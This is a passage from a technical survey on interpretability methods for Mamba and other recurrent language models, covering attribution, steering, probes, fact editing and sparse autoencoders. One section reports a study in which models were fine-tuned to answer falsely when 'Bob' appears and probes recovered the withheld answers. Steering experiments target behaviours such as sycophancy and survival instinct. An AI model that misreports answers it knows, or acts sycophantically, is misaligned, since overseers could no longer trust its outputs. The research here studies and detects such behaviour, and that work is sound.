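On German-to-English translation, they compared the links with human word alignments. For the smaller Mamba model, the error rate was 0.84 for hidden attention and 0.46 for LaTIM. These figures come from each method's best layer, and a user without reference alignments would not know which layer to use. Among methods that cover the whole model, MambaLRP had a lower error than LaTIM's ALTI-Logit in all six comparisons. Agreement with human alignments shows only that a map looks sensible, since a model might translate a word using different evidence than a person would.

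### Passing relevance backwards

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) uses layer-wise relevance propagation. This method takes the score of the predicted class and divides it among the inputs of the last layer, then divides each share among the inputs of the layer before, and so on down to the tokens. The total should stay the same at every layer, which is called conservation. The simplest way to divide the score is to multiply each input by its gradient. For a linear layer such as y = 2x_1 + 3x_2, this gives 2x_1 and 3x_2, which add up to y.

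In Mamba it goes wrong because the input also sets the gates. Ali and colleagues describe a one-number layer that counts the current run of 1s. It uses the input as its own gate, a_t = x_t, with b = c = 1:

h_t = x_t h_{t−1} + x_t

For the input 1, 1, 1, the output is 3. The gradients are 1, 2 and 3, so gradient times input assigns a total relevance of 6 to an output of 3. The later tokens receive extra relevance because changing them would also change the gates. With the gates held constant, each token receives a relevance of 1, and the total equals the output.

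For the recurrence, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compute a_t, b_t and c_t as usual, then treat them as constants in the backward pass. Relevance then flows through exactly the hidden attention weights, but it is computed separately for each channel and keeps its sign. They found two other places where relevance is not conserved. SiLU creates extra relevance, which they prevent by treating its sigmoid as a constant. The output gate doubles relevance because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, just as gradient times input gives 2x², twice the output, for y = x². They correct this by treating half of the product as a constant.

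They tested the method by replacing tokens or image patches in order of relevance and tracking the predicted class's score. The measure is the area under the score curve when the least relevant are replaced first, minus the area when the most relevant are replaced first. Random relevance scores give about zero.

| | Medical biographies, Mamba-130M | Medical biographies, Mamba-2.8B | ImageNet, vision Mamba |
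|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | −1.43 | −0.02 |
| Relevance propagation without the Mamba rules | 2.22 | 5.31 | 2.55 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 3.13 | 5.33 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 3.91 | 7.08 | 4.72 |

Most of the gain comes from the rule that holds the recurrence's parameters constant. The ImageNet score fell to 0.14 without that rule, but was 4.02 without the rule for the gate and 4.62 without the rule for SiLU. The maps also revealed a shortcut in the image model, which had relied on a Chinese watermark for one of its predictions.

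MambaLRP's strong results here don't contradict its poor result on copying. Replacing tokens tests which inputs matter to the final prediction, which is what MambaLRP scores. The copying test used heatmaps from the one layer where the models had learned to copy, which suits methods that describe single layers.

### Tokens that act by changing the weights

Holding the gates constant makes the tokens' contributions sum to the output, but it leaves out any effect a token has through the gates. If the counting layer reads 1, 1, 0, 1, its output is 1. The third token has a weight of 1 and a value of 0, so its contribution is 0. Yet this token reset the count, and changing it to a 1 would raise the output to 4.

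Transformers have a version of this problem, since their attention weights also depend on the input. Apart from the normalisation, though, the weight between two tokens in a transformer depends only on those two positions, while in Mamba every token in between can also change it.

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) assigns credit for these effects by running the model on the real input and on a reference, then dividing up the change in the output. Where two factors of a product both change, it splits their joint effect equally between them. In the counting example, with 1, 1, 1, 1 as the reference, the output falls from 4 to 1 and the third token receives the whole change of −3. With 0, 0, 0, 0 as the reference, the third token matches the reference and receives nothing.

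The choice of reference matters just as much in practice. On a vision Mamba, maps computed against a black image and against a uniform image of average colour had a rank correlation of 0.11. In the patch-replacement test, MambaLIFT scored higher than MambaLRP on both the smaller model (4.16 to 3.88) and the larger one (3.81 to 3.72). When Kakati and Puhan blurred the patches instead of filling them with the average colour, the two methods scored about the same. This suggests that MambaLRP loses little on image classification by ignoring the gates' effects, even though it can in principle miss them completely.

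Kakati and Puhan also tested whether the relevance MambaLIFT assigns to a mechanism predicts how the class score changes when that mechanism is reset to its reference value. Resetting one mechanism at a time, they found correlations of 0.29 for the content written into the state, −0.09 for the input-dependent parameters and −0.11 for the memory carried between steps. Attributions that add up exactly can therefore still predict the effects of interventions poorly.

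### Scores that follow the reading order

Decay favours recent tokens, and this can affect the scores regardless of the input. Trędowicz and colleagues studied a video model that reads each clip in two passes. One pass runs backwards, and the model makes its prediction at the end, right after reading the first frame. MambaLRP gave the first frame the highest score in 67% of clips from one dataset, compared with about 6% by chance. It scored earlier frames higher even on clips of pure noise.

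Their own method, READ, keeps only the row of weights at the position where the model makes its prediction, whereas the full set of hidden attention matrices for a 16-frame clip would take up 1.3 terabytes. READ multiplies those weights by the inputs and scores how strongly each result supports the predicted class. It also divides each frame's score by the square root of a measure of how much any content at that frame's position could contribute. After this division, the first frame scored highest in 28% of the same clips.

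A preference for the first frame may not be an error, because a model with decay may actually rely more on what it read last. Results from removal tests were mixed. READ ranked whole frames better than MambaLRP on instructional videos (0.298 against 0.253), about equally well on a second dataset and worse on a third. MambaLRP ranked regions within frames better on all three datasets.

### Is attention an explanation at all?

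Researchers disagree about what attention weights explain, even in transformers. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) showed that quite different attention weights could often produce the same prediction. Others replied that the weights are still informative in many uses. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite the criticism as a reason to prefer relevance propagation. Ali and colleagues acknowledge it but note that attention maps have proved useful.

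This dispute also applies to Mamba when its state-space layers are rewritten as attention. LaTIM and MambaLRP partly address it by scoring contributions instead of weights alone. But a position in a late layer holds information from many tokens, so even an exact contribution from position 5 may not come from the word at position 5. Replacing words in the input cannot show whether the model uses a particular link between positions, because every replacement also changes the gates. A more direct test is to cut the link inside the model and measure the change in the output.

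## Do probes, steering and circuit methods carry over to state-space language models?

Since 2024, researchers have tried several transformer interpretability techniques on Mamba and RWKV, including cutting a link inside the model. How much adapting a technique needs depends mainly on which part of the model it acts on. Both architectures keep the residual stream, so tools that read or edit it can run unchanged. Mamba has no attention heads or MLPs, so researchers have to choose a substitute component for tools that act on those. Barez and colleagues still list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

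### Steering the stream and steering the state

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, began with steering vectors. They compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba with BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same text, and a 7-billion-parameter RWKV with Llama 2. The vectors came from two-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct. Each question appeared twice, once with the answer letter that fits the behaviour and once with the other letter. The steering vector is the difference between the average residual streams at that letter:

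v = mean(h | behaviour) − mean(h | opposite)

The researchers then added a multiple of v, usually between −3 and 3, while the model answered. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. It hardly changed sycophancy in either model. RWKV responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but its responses were more consistent across layers. All these comparisons use the best layer for each setting, so the effects would probably be weaker if the layer had to be chosen in advance.

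Steering can also target a recurrent model's hidden state. Paulo and colleagues computed the same difference of averages there and called the result state steering. A single edit to the state can last for many tokens, since the gates determine how quickly it fades, whereas residual-stream steering repeats the addition at every token. In one demonstration, they took the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English" and added half of it to RWKV's state just before the model's reply. RWKV then wrote its story about dogs in French. They showed a few such stories and did not measure how often the method works.

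On the two-choice questions, state steering worked in both recurrent models. Combining it with ordinary steering usually helped slightly, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest this is because an edit to the residual stream already reaches the state through later writes.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) tries to find where steering Mamba would matter most. It trains sparse autoencoders to compress Mamba's activations into a low-dimensional summary, rather than to build a large dictionary of nameable features. The summary helps locate subspaces that act as bottlenecks, and the researchers then either steer those subspaces or change the architecture around them.

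### Reading predictions and withheld answers

The logit lens needs only a residual stream and an output matrix, so it also runs on recurrent models. Paulo and colleagues tested it alongside the tuned lens, which first passes each layer's state through a learned linear map and shift:

TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(M_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

Training sets M_ℓ and b_ℓ so that the prediction from layer ℓ matches the model's final one. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer and improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers, both lenses mostly returned the latest input token. Mamba uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score outputs, so an embedding that has barely changed gives its own token the highest score. A transformer that used one matrix for both should have the same problem.

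The third test measured whether a probe can recover an answer that a model has learned to misreport. The researchers fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven true-or-false tasks to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and make systematic errors when "Bob" did. They trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions where the two characters disagree. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

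| Probe | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search, trained without labels on all prompts | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Probe scores varied widely by task. In Mamba, the difference-in-means probe scored 0.98 on judging sentiment and 0.52 on squaring numbers. A detector that used the probes' outputs to flag hard Bob questions as unusual scored slightly lower on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on BTLM (0.81 to 0.85). With only one base model of each kind, differences this small are weak evidence about recurrence in general. The results do show that a probe can recover some withheld answers from a recurrent model without any change to the method.

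### Finding and editing a fact

Factual recall is a harder test because the transformer account of it relies on specific components. In that account, MLPs in the early and middle layers add information about a subject at the subject's last token, and attention later moves the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, looked for the same division of labour in Mamba-2.8B and compared it with Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of the same size.

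They used activation patching on 400 facts. One prompt might mention Michael Jordan, whose sport is basketball, and the other Pelé, so that the model answers "soccer". The researchers copied one activation from the Jordan run into the Pelé run and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" came back:

indirect effect = (p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)

If the probability is 0.8 in the Jordan run, 0.1 in the Pelé run and 0.45 after the patch, the indirect effect is 0.5.

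Patching carried over to Mamba. Its effect was strong in the same two places as in transformers: at the subject's last token in early and middle layers, and at the prompt's last token in late layers. The output of Mamba's recurrence mattered only at the late site, much like attention. No component specialised in the early site as MLPs do in Pythia. The output gate came closest, but its effect was weak.

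To edit facts, Sharma and colleagues therefore had to try several weight matrices. They used ROME, a 2022 method that treats a matrix W as a lookup table. The input at the subject's last token is the key k, and ROME searches for an output v that makes the model give a new answer, such as England for the country whose president is Emmanuel Macron. The simplest edit that stores v under k is

W_new = W + (v − W k) kᵀ / (kᵀ k)

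The new matrix maps k to v and gives the same outputs as before for inputs at right angles to k. If k has unit length, Gated DeltaNet applies the same overwrite to its hidden state when α and β are both 1, whereas ROME changes the model's weights permanently. ROME also adjusts the formula to disturb other facts less.

In a transformer, ROME edits the last matrix of an MLP. In Mamba, the researchers tested edits to three matrices: one feeds the convolution and recurrence, one feeds the output gate, and one writes the block's output to the residual stream. They scored 2,000 edits on whether the new answer became more likely than the old one, whether it still did when the prompt was reworded, and whether neighbouring facts stayed the same. Editing any of the three matrices worked in a range of early and middle layers. Edits to the output matrix worked best overall, while edits to the gate matrix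 failed abruptly at some middle layers.

Sharma and colleagues also compared how Mamba and Pythia get from a subject to a fact. For each relation, such as a person's sport, they replaced this computation with a single linear map, estimated from the Jacobians at five examples. These maps recovered more than half of the facts for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. In both models, they failed when a relation had many possible answers.

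### Blocking the path between two tokens

In a transformer, a researcher can block information from passing from one token to another by setting an attention weight to zero. Sharma and colleagues judged this difficult in Mamba because of the convolution and SiLU before the recurrence. They instead replaced a token's input to the convolution with an average value, which keeps information specific to that token from reaching any later token in that layer. Replacing the subject's inputs damaged recall in early layers and again around layers 43 to 48. The intervention is imprecise because it also changes every token between the subject and the end of the prompt.

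In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) cut single links between tokens by setting one entry of the hidden attention matrix to zero. They tested Mamba, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba on 672 facts that all the compared models knew, cutting the links in nine consecutive layers at a time. Blocking the path from the subject to the last token in the later middle layers hurt recall in all three models, and also in GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral.

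GPT-2 depended on the words that express the relation mainly in its early layers, while the Mamba models depended on them mainly in their late layers. The transformers also relied heavily on the first token of the text, but the Mamba models did not.

When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers of the original Mamba, the probability of the correct answer rose to almost 1, however low it had been before. This result is still unexplained. Removing information should not normally raise the probability that much, so blocking the link probably also has another effect, such as pushing later computations into an unusual range. The researchers acknowledge that the edited runs are unnatural, and rely on the fact that most effects appear only in particular layers.

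They also cut links for only some of the state's features, chosen by how fast each one decays. Between two tokens, a Mamba feature shrinks by a factor of

a^(Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_k)

where a is a learned constant for the feature and each Δ is a step size that depends on the token. If the step sizes add up to 10, a feature with a = 0.9 keeps 35% of its value and one with a = 0.1 keeps about one part in ten billion. Blocking the slowest third of features from the subject did nearly as much damage as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest third did almost nothing. A transformer has no comparable constant that indicates in advance which parts can carry information over long distances.

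### Matching features across architectures

Patching compares where two models process a fact, but not whether they represent text with similar features. To compare features, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, with 24,576 features per layer. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's features for the one with the most correlated activations over a million tokens.

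The best matches between Mamba and Pythia features had an average correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for two Pythias trained from different random starts and 0.81 for two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the random start did. Individual neurons showed almost no matches between Pythia and Mamba, so the similarity appears only after the autoencoders have split the activations into features.

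The comparison slightly favours Mamba because it has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, which gives twice as many candidates for each match. The closest matches were also mostly simple features that respond to a single word, suffix or punctuation mark. Features for broader themes usually matched less closely, with scores between 0.3 and 0.8. But the matches fell at similar relative depths. A feature in layer 5 of Pythia, for example, usually had its counterpart near layer 10 of Mamba.

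### A circuit that runs one token late

Induction means continuing a repeated pattern, such as predicting "B" after "A" because "A B" came earlier. In a transformer's pair of induction heads, the first head copies information about A to the position of B. When A appears again, the second head attends to that position and copies B.

Wang and colleagues traced the same behaviour in Mamba-130M by patching individual paths. The hidden state in layer 17 had the largest effect. The important information entered that state at the token after B rather than at B, because the short convolution had combined A and B there.

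In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found the same delay in a larger model and a different task. In a typical prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office, and Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to someone. The model should answer "Lucas", the only name that isn't repeated. In the well-known transformer circuit for this task, "name mover" heads at the last word attend to the earlier names and mainly copy the unrepeated one (*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, 2025).

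Mamba-370M solves about 96% of these prompts without attention heads. To find where it moves names between tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso blocked that movement in all 48 layers, then restored it one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Every set of restored layers they found included layers 15 and 39. In layer 39, the convolution shifted each name to the next token before the recurrence stored it.

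They then averaged layer 39's input for each name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the model's preferred answer as intended in more than 95% of cases. The averages transferred well among the first three name positions, but much less well between those and the two positions where names repeat. The convolution covers too few tokens to distinguish a first mention from a repeat, so an earlier layer must mark the difference. They did not find how it does this, although the model needs that information to choose the right name.

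For the wider circuit, they used an automated method called edge attribution patching. It estimates the importance of the connection from layer i to layer j from one gradient calculation, without a separate run for each connection:

importance ≈ (corrupted output of i − normal output of i) · gradient at the input of j

Keeping only the top connections and then pruning inside the layers with a slower method produced a circuit with 88% accuracy on new prompts. The method works on Mamba because layers still pass information by adding to the residual stream, but it doesn't show what each connection does.

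In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) explained why the convolution matters by training small models from scratch on pairs of symbols. Given "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", for example, the model should answer 3. They corrupted the first C, which made the answer impossible to recover, and then restored the normal activation at one position between the first and second layers. They tested a transformer, Mamba, DeltaNet and Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for models of width 256.

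| | No corruption | Restored at the value (3) | Restored at the final C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 98.5% | 98.5% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 5% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

The transformer and Based stored the pair at the value by the end of the first layer and looked it up in the second. Mamba and DeltaNet had already finished the lookup at the final C, which at first suggested that they did not use induction.

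Patching inside Mamba's first layer showed that Mamba does perform both steps of induction, but in one layer, where a patch on the residual stream cannot separate them. In nine of the ten trained models that learned the task to any useful degree, the convolution moved the key to the token after its value, and the recurrence then retrieved the pair from there. Mamba models without the convolution failed to learn the task.

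The mechanism also depends on the task. In a second test, Arora and colleagues generated symbols from a grammar, so that related symbols could be any distance apart. Mamba learned this task even without its convolution. In that case, it split the computation across two layers and stored the pair at the value, as a transformer does.

These delays also affect the knockout experiments. If the convolution has copied information from the end of the subject's name into the next token, that information can still reach the end of the prompt after the hidden attention from the name is cut. A knockout with little effect is therefore weaker evidence in Mamba than in a transformer.

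### Two sets of heads that pass the same test

Researchers often conclude that a set of components is the circuit because the set responds to something and silencing it damages the model. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) found a case in Mamba-2 where this argument supports two almost entirely different sets of components.

In Mamba's state sink, many units have an unusually large step size Δ at boundary tokens, such as the start of the text or a newline, and so overwrite much of the hidden state. Transformers similarly place much of their attention on the first token, but they do so because softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, even when no token is useful to the head. This explanation does not apply to Mamba, which has no softmax.

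Jiang and Zhang selected one set of heads whose Δ rose specifically at the start of the text and another set with the highest activation. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads. The researchers silenced each set and measured, in nats, how much more the model's prediction error rose than when they silenced the same number of random heads. An increase of one nat means that the typical probability given to the correct token falls to about 37% of its former value.

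| Heads silenced | 1.3B, after start of text | 1.3B, predicting newlines | 2.7B, after start of text | 2.7B, predicting newlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Second set | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| First set without shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Second set without shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

A negative number means that silencing the heads did less damage than silencing random ones. The few shared heads matter, but they do not explain the whole result, because in every column at least one set still has a clear effect without them. Which set has this effect depends on the model and the test.

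The signal used to find the heads, the token-dependent part of Δ, also did not explain their importance. Changing it in the first set raised the error by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The 2.7-billion-parameter model found a fact in a 1,024-token text in all 30 trials with the first set intact, but in none with it silenced. Silencing a random set of the same size made no difference.

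Several sets of heads can pass the same test, so neither silencing a set nor keeping only that set can establish that a circuit is the only one. Suppose one group of heads stores a fact and another reads it. Silencing either group destroys recall, so two researchers could each find one group and report an equally strong result. If each group can instead recall the fact alone, silencing one changes nothing, but either would pass as the full circuit in a test that keeps it and silences the other.

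A successful ablation therefore supports the claim that the components contribute, but not that the computation happens only there. Jiang and Zhang propose a check that takes little extra work: selecting components again with a different kind of probe, then silencing those that appear in only one of the two sets. More specific interventions also help. Swapping names in layer 39 produced a particular new answer, which is better evidence about what that layer carries than a general rise in error would be.

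Jiang and Zhang suspect the cause is that all channels in a Mamba-2 head share one Δ. In the original Mamba, where each channel has its own Δ, the probe tracked the effect on prediction error more closely. But in the fact-finding test on that model, silencing a different set of strongly activated channels also reduced success to zero, so Mamba-2 may not be the only model where the test gives multiple answers. If shared gates are the cause, Gated DeltaNet is a natural model to check next, because its decay factor α also applies to a whole head.

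### What each tool needs to act on

| Tool | Target in a transformer | Target in Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors, lenses, probes, sparse autoencoders | Residual stream | Residual stream |
| Patching whole layers | Residual stream | Residual stream, plus sites inside the block |
| Editing facts | Last matrix of an MLP | Output matrix of the block |
| Blocking one token from another | Attention weight | Hidden attention weight, and the convolution separately |
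| Explaining a circuit's parts | Heads and MLPs | Convolution, recurrence and output gate |
| State steering | No fixed-size state | Hidden state |

The tools in the first row transfer unchanged, although their results can still vary with the model. Layer-level patching also runs unchanged, but in Mamba it can treat two steps as one. The remaining methods require choosing which part of the model to target, and a poor choice can produce a result that seems clear but describes the wrong part. Feature dictionaries trained on the residual stream also miss information that a layer keeps in its state and has not yet read out, so newer methods such as WriteSAE work directly on the state writes.

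## Can the recurrent state itself be broken down into features?

Dictionaries trained on a layer's output miss information that remains in the layer's state, and state steering changes the state as a whole. To break the state into features, we need dictionary entries that can replace individual writes to it.

### Writing to a matrix and reading from it

In Gated DeltaNet, each token adds the outer product of a value v and a key k to a matrix S. Rearranging the update from the first section, as *STEPQuant* (2026) does, shows what each token contributes:

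S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − α_t S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ

The term S_{t−1} k_t is the value the old state returns for the new key. The layer writes only the difference between the new value and this old one.

Take a 2-by-2 state that starts at zero, with α and β both 1. Token 1 has key (1, 0) and value (5, 5), token 2 has key (0, 1) and value (0, 5), and token 3 has key (0.6, 0.8) and value (8, 7).

| After token | Rows of the state | Query (1, 0) returns | Query (0, 1) returns | Query (0.6, 0.8) returns |
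|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0), (5, 0) | (5, 5) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
| 2 | (5, 0), (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (0, 5) | (3, 7) |
| 3 | (8, 4), (5, 5) | (8, 5) | (4, 5) | (8, 7) |

Before the layer processes token 3, that token's key returns (3, 7), which falls short of its value by (5, 0), so the layer adds a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (0, 0). The state now stores token 3's value exactly, but the first two keys no longer return exactly the right values. A 2-by-2 state can hold only two keys at right angles to each other, so a third must interfere with at least one of them.

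An entry from an ordinary dictionary is a single vector. It could replace a value but has no key, so nothing determines which later queries would retrieve it. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the state of each recurrent head is a 128 by 128 matrix, or 16,384 numbers. A researcher could flatten this matrix into a vector and train an ordinary dictionary on it, but each entry could then mix many writes.

### Dictionary entries shaped like writes

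Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, gives the dictionary entries the same form as the model's writes. Each entry is an outer product v_i w_iᵀ, in which w_i acts as the key and v_i as the value. It takes 256 numbers to describe instead of 16,384. (Young writes the model's update in transposed form, as k vᵀ, but pairs w_i with the query, which matches the order used here.)

To train the dictionaries, Young ran 5,000 web passages of 1,024 tokens through Qwen3.5-0.8B and recorded the states of individual heads in three layers. Training minimises

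|S_t − M − Σ_i a_i v_i w_iᵀ|² + λ L_dead

where M is the head's average state and the sum covers only the 32 entries with the largest coefficients a_i. The last term revives entries that have stopped being used. It did not save most of them: in the head that Young studied most closely, only 316 of 2,048 entries were active on held-out text.

Despite the method's name, this loss compares states rather than writes. The state after 500 tokens combines what remains of 500 writes, and training does not force an entry to match any one of them. Young compared entries with writes afterwards. For 222 of the 316 active entries, which the paper calls registers, the typical cosine with the model's own write was about 0.26, where 1 means the same direction. For the other 94, it was close to zero. Some registers were easy to describe, such as one that responded to punctuation next to list numbers and one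 that responded to pieces of newly introduced names.

### Swapping one write for one entry

In the main test, Young replaces a single write at a position where the dictionary is active. He swaps the model's own term β_t v_t k_tᵀ for a_i v_i w_iᵀ, where i is the dictionary entry with the largest coefficient, and lets the model continue. The score is the KL divergence between the model's new output distribution and its original one, which is zero if the two are identical. For comparison, one run deletes the write and another inserts a random entry with the same coefficient.

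| | Median KL, chosen entry | Median KL, deletion | Median KL, random entry | Chosen entry beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

In the Qwen model, the chosen entry beat deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions. The result does not depend on a single head, since the average over the 15 usable heads in layer 9 was 89.3%. Random entries usually did more damage than deletion, so the direction of the chosen entry matters.

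Doing better than deletion is still a weak standard for an explanation. A perfect substitute would have a KL divergence of zero, and the medians for the chosen entries are far above zero. In layer 9, swapping in the chosen entry changed the model's most likely next token at about 40% of positions, compared with roughly 65 to 70% for deletion.

Deletion is also an unusually damaging baseline, because it removes the new value while the old one stays erased. In the 2-by-2 example, deleting token 3's write makes its key return (0, 0), whereas the key would have returned (3, 7) if token 3 had never appeared. An entry can therefore beat deletion by putting something plausible where the erased value was.

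Even an entry that only weakly resembles the true write can also be closer to it than deletion is. An entry with a cosine of 0.26 to the write, scaled to the best possible size, removes 0.26², or about 7%, of the squared error that deletion leaves. Resemblance to the write may not decide the test at all, since entries whose typical cosine with the write was below zero still beat deletion at 91.5% of positions.

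A dictionary can also score highly without entries shaped like writes. As a baseline, Young trained an ordinary dictionary on flattened states and replaced each write with the single outer product that best fitted the dictionary's reconstruction. In layer 9 of the Qwen model, this replacement beat deleting the write 91.36% of the time, compared with 91.25% for WriteSAE. In a separate run on Mamba-2, WriteSAE did better than the baseline, 82.9% to 76.3%.

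### Predicting the effect on the next token

A state write has a useful property that a change to the residual stream lacks: its later path through the layer is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a researcher adds a small multiple of v_i w_iᵀ to the state at position t₀. The layer's later writes are the same with and without this change, so they cancel in the comparison. What remains shrinks by the forget gate α at every step and loses any part that lies along a later key. If w_i is nearly at right angles to those keys, only the gates matter, and a query q_t at position t retrieves v_i in proportion to w_i · q_t. For a change of size 1, the effect on a token's score before the softmax (its logit) is then roughly

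Δlogit ≈ G (w_i · q_t) (v_i · u),  G = α_{t₀+1} ⋯ α_t

where u is the token's row in the output matrix. With gates of 0.9 over three tokens, w_i · q_t = 0.5 and v_i · u = 2, the logit rises by 0.73. After 20 tokens it would rise by only 0.12.

The formula matched measured changes with a median R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. The paper's main text says the formula has no fitted parameters, but an appendix fits G by least squares, with a separate value for each combination of prompt, entry and evaluated token. The fitted G also absorbs whatever later layers do to v_i. The 0.98 is therefore much less impressive as a prediction, although the fitted values did roughly follow the product of the gates. The fit also holds only for the most affected tokens, and R² had fallen to about 0.05 by the 50th token.

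Edits at single positions are a harder test of the formula. It correctly predicted whether a target token's logit would rise or fall in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between the predicted and measured sizes of the change was only 0.16. A steering test wrote the direction given by the formula at three consecutive positions, at three times the normal size. For target tokens initially ranked between 100 and 1,000, this raised the share of continuations containing the target from 33.3% to 100%, but it never produced the out-of-context targets.

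### Where the method stops working

When Young retrained the dictionary from different random starts, the number of registers stayed about the same, but fewer than 1% of entries reappeared. A label such as "newly introduced names" therefore describes an entry in one dictionary and may not correspond to a unit that the model uses.

The swap test also failed on Qwen3.5-4B, a larger model from the same family. With the same training recipe, swapping in dictionary entries beat deletion at 48% of 600 positions, which is no better than chance. The larger model's dictionary had the lower reconstruction error, so undertraining alone does not explain the failure. Young concludes that reconstructing states and matching writes are different goals that diverge as models get larger, and suggests training on the writes directly.

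The same split is sharper in a DeltaNet model without forget gates. Some of its entries had a cosine of 0.997 with the model's writes, the best match in any model tested, yet they beat deletion only 48.3% of the time. Young attributes this to the lack of decay, which lets accumulated history dominate the state, so an entry matches the average write rather than the one being replaced. On RWKV-7, entries beat deletion 45.3% of the time.

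The formula does not transfer either. Its R² was −0.07 on Mamba-2 and −0.05 on Qwen3.5-4B, and a negative value means guessing the average would have been more accurate. Steering with it had no effect in 3,600 trials on Mamba-2. Young attributes the weaker results outside Gated DeltaNet partly to the shape of the writes, and describes Mamba-2's writes as diagonal. But Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, also write the Mamba-2 update as an outer product, so shape alone probably does not explain the difference.

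### Features that turn as they age

A dictionary assumes that a feature keeps roughly the same direction. In a recurrent state it may not, because every update transforms what is already there. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands*, studied this in tiny networks that had to repeat each input after a delay of k steps. If the recurrence is linear, an input that arrived s steps ago contributes

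W_hˢ W_x x_{t−s}

to the state, where W_x writes the input and W_h carries the state forward. The same input therefore has a different direction at each age. A network that must remember more ages than it has dimensions has to let those directions overlap, which the researchers call temporal superposition.

Suppose the state has two numbers, and each step rotates it by 90 degrees and halves it. An input of 1 enters as (−4, 0), then becomes (0, −2), (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and so on. If the output is the first number, with negative values replaced by zero, the network outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, repeating the input after exactly two steps. Before then, the stored input doesn't affect the output because the first number is negative or zero. Trained networks with this kind of output learned similar arrangements when inputs were rare.

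Inputs have to be rare because those still waiting to be output can interfere with each other. If a second input of 1 arrives just as the first is due, the state is (1, 0) + (−4, 0) = (−3, 0), and the output is 0 instead of 1. Sharma, Proca and colleagues distinguish this kind of error, in which several inputs combine to look like something else, from one in which a single input leaks into the output at the wrong time.

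A dictionary trained on such states might need a separate entry for the same input at each age, and a researcher could mistake these entries for unrelated features. In the onion representations of small GRUs, position instead changes the size of a symbol's representation. The problem should be milder in Gated DeltaNet, where the forget gate shrinks a write and only later erasures change its direction. In RWKV-7, each key dimension has its own decay rate, so old writes change direction as they fade. It is less clear how common these arrangements are. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that roughly 8% to 54% of the trained networks had the geometries that the analysis describes.

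### How much the state holds, and what gets in

The size of the matrix limits how many independent associations it can keep. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* that a d-by-d state has rank at most min(t, d) after t tokens, because each write raises the rank by at most one. In Qwen3-Next, a hybrid that also uses Gated DeltaNet, about half of the recurrent heads reached a rank close to the limit of 128, while the others stayed far below it. The same heads reached high rank on ordinary text, code and mathematics.

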